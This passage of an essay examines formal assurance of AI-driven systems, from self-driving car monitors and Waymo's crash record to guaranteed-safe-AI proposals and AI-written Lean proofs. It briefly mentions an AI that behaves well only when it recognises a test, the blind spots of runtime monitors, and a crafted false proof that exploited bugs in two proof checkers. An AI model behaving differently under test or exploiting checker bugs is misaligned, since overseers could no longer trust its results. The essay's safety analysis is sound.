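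The system could keep the bicycle as an unlikely possibility, but then it would have to slow down behind every decorated van. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, a slide deck with the same title as the paper, say more cautiously that the second level "typically" increases uncertainty. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because if the model includes enough objects that may not be there, the monitor can't approve any action, even though a car on a freeway has to take one.

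### Later experiments

According to the 2022 slides, the design still needs experimental validation, which Jha and others have begun. Jha's *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI* reports tests on street scenes from Boston and Singapore. A standard network labelled 88.7% of fully visible objects correctly, but only 79.2% of half-hidden ones. A system that also used the surrounding objects as context scored 95.5% and 93.1%. For half-hidden bicycles, the standard network scored 2.4% and the context system 31.4%.

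Context therefore helps a great deal, but the better system still mislabelled more than two-thirds of half-hidden bicycles, the rarest class in the data. The test also measured labels on individual objects, not whether a model of the whole street stays safely approximate while a car drives through it.

*Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, by Roy, Cobb and colleagues, describes a two-layer monitor based on the same theories of perception. One layer learns which combinations of image, label and explanation are normal for the network, and the other uses the wider context. Jha is a co-author but Shankar isn't. Both layers are learned. Jha defends this by arguing that if monitors could do without learned components, the main system could too. That is probably right, but it means someone also has to assure the monitor's networks.

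### Test miles and Waymo's record

Why not just drive the cars and count the crashes? Jha and colleagues reject this on the strength of a 2016 calculation from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, ask how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. A car that is only as safe as a human should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, so

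Rⁿ = 0.05, with R = 1 − 0.0000000109

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, even if there were no deaths. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the same areas and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent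 study of about 50 million miles that also found a large reduction.

This is strong evidence that a car with learned perception can be much safer than the average human on city streets. The 2020 paper's claim that such systems will "always" fail too often now depends heavily on how safe they are required to be. The same group's 2022 slides set the requirement at a hundred times better than human drivers, with failure rates of one in a billion or lower. By Waymo's figures, its cars are between five and six times better for injuries and roughly nineteen times better for serious crashes. At 30 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about nine million hours, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about a billion failure-free hours to support a rate of one failure per billion hours.

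Waymo hasn't passed RAND's test either, although the mileage is nearly the same. US drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, and Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. RAND's calculation also treats the failure rate as constant, while Waymo pools the results of many software versions. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer makes the same point about changing software in an interview for Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Kalra and Paddock also asked what a company could demonstrate before release, whereas Waymo built up these miles on public roads without a driver. Waymo itself says that the crash record doesn't establish that a release is safe enough. It judges that before release, using a safety case.

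The comparison also leaves out freeways. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused its freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents in May had already led to corrective measures, which evidently weren't enough. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would not include these events.

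As Sataua describes them, the incidents could have happened because perception missed the closure or because planning handled it badly. If the closure was missing from the world model, a monitor using that model would have approved the plan. Jha and colleagues' 2022 slides include a higher layer that distinguishes an open freeway from roadworks, but that layer is also learned.

### Guarding AI or trusting it

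Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assurance. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and analysis. In the dependability perspective, which they favour, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that can be assured. Shankar is not an author, so these are the views of Rushby, his long-standing colleague, and Rushby's collaborator Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London.

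They still like the two-level predictive design but give it a smaller role. In their view it justifies only "modest confidence", and safety should rest on a conventionally engineered emergency backup that doesn't use AI to perceive the world. The predictive system should keep the car out of dangerous situations so that the backup rarely has to brake hard. The 2020 paper, which Rushby co-wrote, had favoured a monitor that shares the car's world model for overall assurance. The newer design doesn't depend on different sensors failing independently, but its backup must be able to recognise every serious danger without AI.

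Bloomfield and Rushby admit that forward collisions aren't the only hazard and that braking isn't always the right response. They cite tests in which existing automatic braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. An empty closed lane wouldn't trigger emergency braking either.

Prior confidence in a design can also let engineers predict more from the same amount of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, with no other information, n hours without failure give only about even odds of another n. If engineers are already 95% confident from examining the design that it contains no faults, the same n hours can support a prediction of about 10n more. The 2022 slides propose using the model-centred argument to supply that prior confidence, so any doubt about the argument's premises also applies to the tenfold gain. With that confidence, a company could start with a small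 fleet and expand as it accumulates safe experience, although early passengers would bear more risk than later ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and that the priority should be the reverse. Their earlier report illustrates the point. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have any AI pilot, because a conventional navigation system can take over when it detects that the drone is about to leave. An autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own fenced track, so that its safety wouldn't depend on a network's ability to recognise pedestrians. A robotaxi company can't restrict its cars to such tracks without excluding most of the streets its passengers want to use.

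## What do his views imply for proposals to prove AI systems safe?

Shankar does not seem to have said publicly what he thinks of proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe, the risks from such systems, or attempts to verify language models. SRI advertises "demonstrably safe, secure, and resilient software and AI systems" in slides that list him as a team member, but without explaining how anyone would demonstrate this for AI. The closest he comes is a one-line prediction in *Shift left / Shift up* (2025), a slide deck he wrote with Ruess, that code and attacks from current language models will probably make software security worse. Any comparison between his views and these proposals is therefore an inference from his work on software and machines, and he might reject parts of it.

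### Guaranteed safe AI and the eight variables

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot provide these. Testers may miss a dangerous behaviour, and a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. The proposals combine a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that others can audit. These parts correspond fairly well to Shankar's if–then statement about physical systems:

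| Guaranteed safe AI | Eight-variables model | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Environment, plant, sensor, actuator and operator premises | Heat leakage, thermometer error, heater delay, what the occupant does |
| AI system | Controller premise | The thermostat's program |
| Safety specification | Requirement | The room stays above 18°C |
| Verifier | Proof of the if–then statement | A proof in PVS |

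The controller row is awkward to apply when the controller is a neural network. One solution is to leave the network out of the proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a design in which the AI's outputs must pass a verifier before they can affect the world, much as a monitor checks a self-driving car's plans.

Probabilities don't fit as neatly. Shankar's statement is all or nothing, while Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the chance of harm. In simple cases one can get from his kind of result to theirs. If six premises together imply the requirement, the requirement can fail only when at least one premise is false, so

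P(requirement fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆

where each p is the chance that one premise is false on a given day. If each is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a cold room is at most 6 in 1,000, whether or not the failures are independent. But the proof supplies none of the six numbers. Someone has to find out how often people open windows in January.

Dalrymple and colleagues also count a weaker result as a guarantee, namely an estimate that is certain to approach a correct bound if the computer runs for long enough. They concede that nobody can rely on the estimate at any particular moment, because the calculation may not yet have found some of the ways the system could fail. The eight-variables model has no counterpart to this kind of guarantee.

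The biggest difference is scope. Under the 2024 definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A thermostat affects one room, but a chatbot that answers millions of people has no fixed system to model, since its effects depend on what each person does with the answer. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, the British research agency that employed Dalrymple when the 2024 paper appeared, describes guarantees for things that AI produces, such as code, chip designs and control systems. These products have boundaries, so Shankar's methods apply to them much more directly.

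### Proofs from the laws of physics

Two of Dalrymple's co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had made a stronger claim a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They start by modelling what an adversary can do, what harm could result, and the surrounding system that makes the harm possible. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about that paper, Max Tegmark says "provable" should mean that the laws of physics rule out the harm, because even a superintelligent adversary must obey them.

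In Tegmark's plan, a person writes a specification, and a powerful AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. Both may be too long for anyone to read, but checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and he says a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. If the AI can't write the program, engineers could train a neural network to do the job, extract the algorithm it has learned and rewrite that as ordinary code. Tegmark and Ziming Liu did this for binary addition, using an automatic method to turn what the network had learned into Python. They then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

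Addition is a convenient example because everyone agrees on the right answer. Nobody has a comparable specification for finding pedestrians. An algorithm extracted from a pedestrian detector might be easier to inspect than the network, but without such a specification it would be no easier to prove correct.

In a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) presents "vericoding", in which AI generates formally verified code, as an alternative to deploying powerful networks directly. He reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Ruess and Shankar similarly argue, under the slogan "Verify then Generate!", that engineers should check the specification first and then generate correct code from it, although they use a conventional compiler rather than AI to generate the code.

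Shankar's examples count against the appeal to physics. The Row Hammer attack on memory chips broke no physical law but exploited something that the usual model of memory leaves out. Ruling out such attacks from physics alone would require a physical model of the actual chips, including their manufacturing flaws. Tegmark's own example of a harm to prevent is an adversary who hacks the nuclear codes and starts a war. Physics doesn't stop an officer from being tricked into handing over the codes, so the proof would also need an operator model, which is a premise about people.

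### Dickson's objections and the reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that formal safety guarantees concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts this point but holds that a rough model is good enough if it errs on the cautious side. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Shankar and his co-authors use the same idea when they ask for a safely approximate world model. He therefore agrees with Dickson that a proof covers only a simplified model of the world, and with the reply that such a proof can still be useful.

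The difficulty is knowing that the model is cautious. The reply mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that uses three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat. The robot beats most people, but that test result doesn't establish a bound on how far the springs can differ from the rubber, and nobody has certified one.

Dickson also argues that a proof about the world needs detailed data on its initial state. According to the reply, this is true only for models that make exact predictions. The thermostat proof partly supports both views. It doesn't need the exact starting temperature, but it needs a lower limit because it fails if the room starts too cold.

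Shankar supports Dickson on the gap between software and machines. Dickson points out that the guarantee for the Mars lander Perseverance covered its onboard program, not the landing. Shankar and Bhatt's gold-and-green diagram marks the same boundary. The reply relies on AI to extend formal models to more complex physical systems.

It also relies on runtime monitors, which compare incoming data with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious controller when the two disagree. These monitors miss the same failures as the prediction errors in the self-driving design, which can't reveal the invisible red cars. A related design checks only that a simple backup controller could still recover from whatever the advanced one does over the next couple of steps. That suits a car, which can usually brake, but it wouldn't help with an AI system that might publish instructions for making a pathogen,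 because the backup controller couldn't undo their release.

Dickson complains that advocates promise failure rates of zero. This is a fair criticism of Tegmark's talk but not of the 2024 definition, which allows a guarantee such as "at most a 1% chance". Shankar's assurance cases also combine proofs with tests and probabilities, so he has no reason to insist on certainty. He would probably welcome the reply's argument that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world and that this one makes them explicit. But explicit assumptions help only if a sceptic can check them easily. A fire inspector can check that a hot duct is nowhere near the fuel, but it is much harder to test a premise about how millions of people will use a chatbot's answers.

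### Certifying language models statistically

Some current work makes narrower claims about language models. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, announces a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois on certifying properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. In the abstract for HKUST's *Formal Methods for the Era of LLMs*, Singh describes certifying safety properties statistically. (One of the papers in Lummis's announcement has "deterministic" in its title, so sampling is not the only method in this field.)

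For statistical guarantees of this kind, someone defines a set of prompts or conversations and how likely each one is, and software samples from that distribution. The result is an upper bound on how often the model gives a bad answer on further samples from the same distribution. If 3,000 sampled conversations contain no dangerous answer, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, by the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for cars.

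Dalrymple and colleagues are less careful when they write that a million safe miles show the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one.

A certificate like this is more useful than a benchmark score because it specifies which conversations it covers. But if a model has a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% allows a thousand dangerous answers each day. People who want a dangerous answer also don't choose their prompts at random. In Shankar's terms, the distribution is an environment assumption, and a determined attacker can easily make it false.

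### "Beyond QED"

The reply to Dickson depends on AI doing much of the mathematical work, as it already has for proofs. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that computer-checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days in Lean, a proof assistant like PVS.

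That April, Shankar presented his slides, *Beyond QED* (2026), at AITPM's *Workshop on AI and Theorem Provers in Mathematics* (2026). He divides a proof's life into four phases and thinks AI can help with all of them. During exploration, it can translate informal mathematics into formal language. During development, it can suggest steps, find useful lemmas and diagnose failures. For presentation, it can tidy and explain the finished proof, and during maintenance it can reorganise the proof so that people can reuse its parts.

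Shankar tested how well Claude could explain a PVS theory for the N-queens puzzle, in which N queens must be placed on an N × N chessboard without attacking one another. He called the answer impressive but "quite hand-wavy". Claude described the search through rows and columns but missed the significance of the types. They allow the search to return a board only if it is a solution, and to report failure only if no solution exists. PVS turns these rules into 21 small proof obligations, and proving them all shows that the program is correct.

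Claude also describes the program as checking whether each queen is safe as it places it, but the program on Shankar's slides fills the whole board before it checks anything. Claude may have seen another version, because it gives the theory a slightly different name. On a 20 × 20 board, the program on the slides would try more than 5 × 10²³ arrangements before it reached a solution, which would take over 16 million years at a billion a second. Shankar was demonstrating elegance rather than speed, but this is also a specification gap, because the program provably finds a solution but the specification doesn't limit how long it can take.

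Shankar warns that handing all proving to AI might save labour but risks building technical debt (work that is hard to understand or change later) and "deskilling human talent". He also asks, without answering, whether AI models will even need proof assistants for ground truth. For safety, the more urgent question is whether people will need them. Being able to check a proof with a separate program is useful because nobody then has to trust the AI that wrote it.

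### Trust in the checker

In *Trust and Automation in Verification Tools*, Shankar (2008) proposed a way to use powerful automation without trusting it. Verification tools can be as complicated as their designers like, provided that a small separate program, itself proved correct, checks their results. People still have to trust this checker. Shankar objected to the more popular method, in which every tool writes out a complete proof, because it could limit what the tools can do and slow them down.

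In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof, and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs.

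This is a warning about multiplying probabilities, as Rushby and Shankar did for a system and its monitor. Two checkers may rarely miss the same bad proof by chance, but someone who searches for a bad proof that both accept can find one, and AI makes such searches easy. The risk from AI provers acting on their own is less clear. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

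In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against storing complete proofs, which use a lot of memory. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence for using a second checker, although the mistakes were found through a deliberate search for bugs, not in ordinary use.

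Lean now has something close to what Shankar proposed in 2008. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Unlike Shankar's design, it works from complete proofs, but it checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds. Users still have to trust the compiler that builds it, the set theory that its consistency proof assumes, and Lean's official kernel, which checked that proof. Con-ron, a translation of the checker into another programming language, reduces the risk from the compiler.

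### The Riemann hypothesis

These checkers had a hard test soon afterwards, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and that several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the proof. The remaining requirement was that Mathlib state the hypothesis correctly, and experts had already vetted its statement.

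Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran checks on both versions, and both passed. He is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI. Its second draft, from 22 November, has 265 pages and derives the hypothesis from thirteen others that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true well before they had a readable account of why. Without a proof assistant, they would have had only Claude's claim that its 17 million lines were correct. The shorter version is also a good sign for Shankar's maintenance phase, though a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer. Sernau's "readable" edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

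### What cheap proofs leave undone

The certification was quick partly because people had agreed on the statement long before anyone had a proof. De Moura, who spoke at the same workshop as Shankar, argued in his slides *Lean* (2026) that AI will write proofs and even draft specifications, but that people will still have to read the formal statement and confirm "yes, this is what I meant". In his workshop abstract, he calls readable specifications the foundation of trust. Ruess and Shankar likewise call specification "undoubtedly the Achilles' heel" and report that errors turn up in specifications at least as often as in implementations.

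Even in mathematics, formal statements can be hard to read correctly. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zeros. Of about 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, around 38 came with code that never states the paper's main theorem. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the English proof it came from is correct, because the AI may have changed the argument in translation. That matters less for safety, where people need a correct theorem but don't need the original English proof.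 But they do need the formal requirement to match what they want, and writing that requirement also means translating from ordinary language.

A misstated theorem is often false, like the one about Fermat, so the attempt to prove it fails and exposes the mistake. According to the blog, the best evidence that the statement about simple groups is right is that the AI proved it. But safety specifications tend to go wrong by leaving something out, which makes them easier to satisfy, as with the sorting program that returns an empty list. A successful proof is then no evidence that the specification is complete.

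A world model can also contain contradictions. One can prove anything from contradictory premises, including that the system is safe, and a powerful prover is more likely than an engineer to find a contradiction and use it. Engineers can guard against this by first using the prover to try to derive a contradiction from the premises alone, before trying to prove safety. If it finds one, the model is wrong.

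Proofs that take little effort to produce are useful for such checks. Shankar says that 95% of the time in formalisation goes into debugging definitions, conjectures, proof attempts and one's own thinking. An AI prover could quickly test hundreds of consequences of a draft specification and return the surprising ones for people to judge. For the thermostat, it could work out within seconds what follows if the room loses 0.5°C a minute instead of 0.1, but someone would still have to measure real rooms in winter to learn which figure is right.
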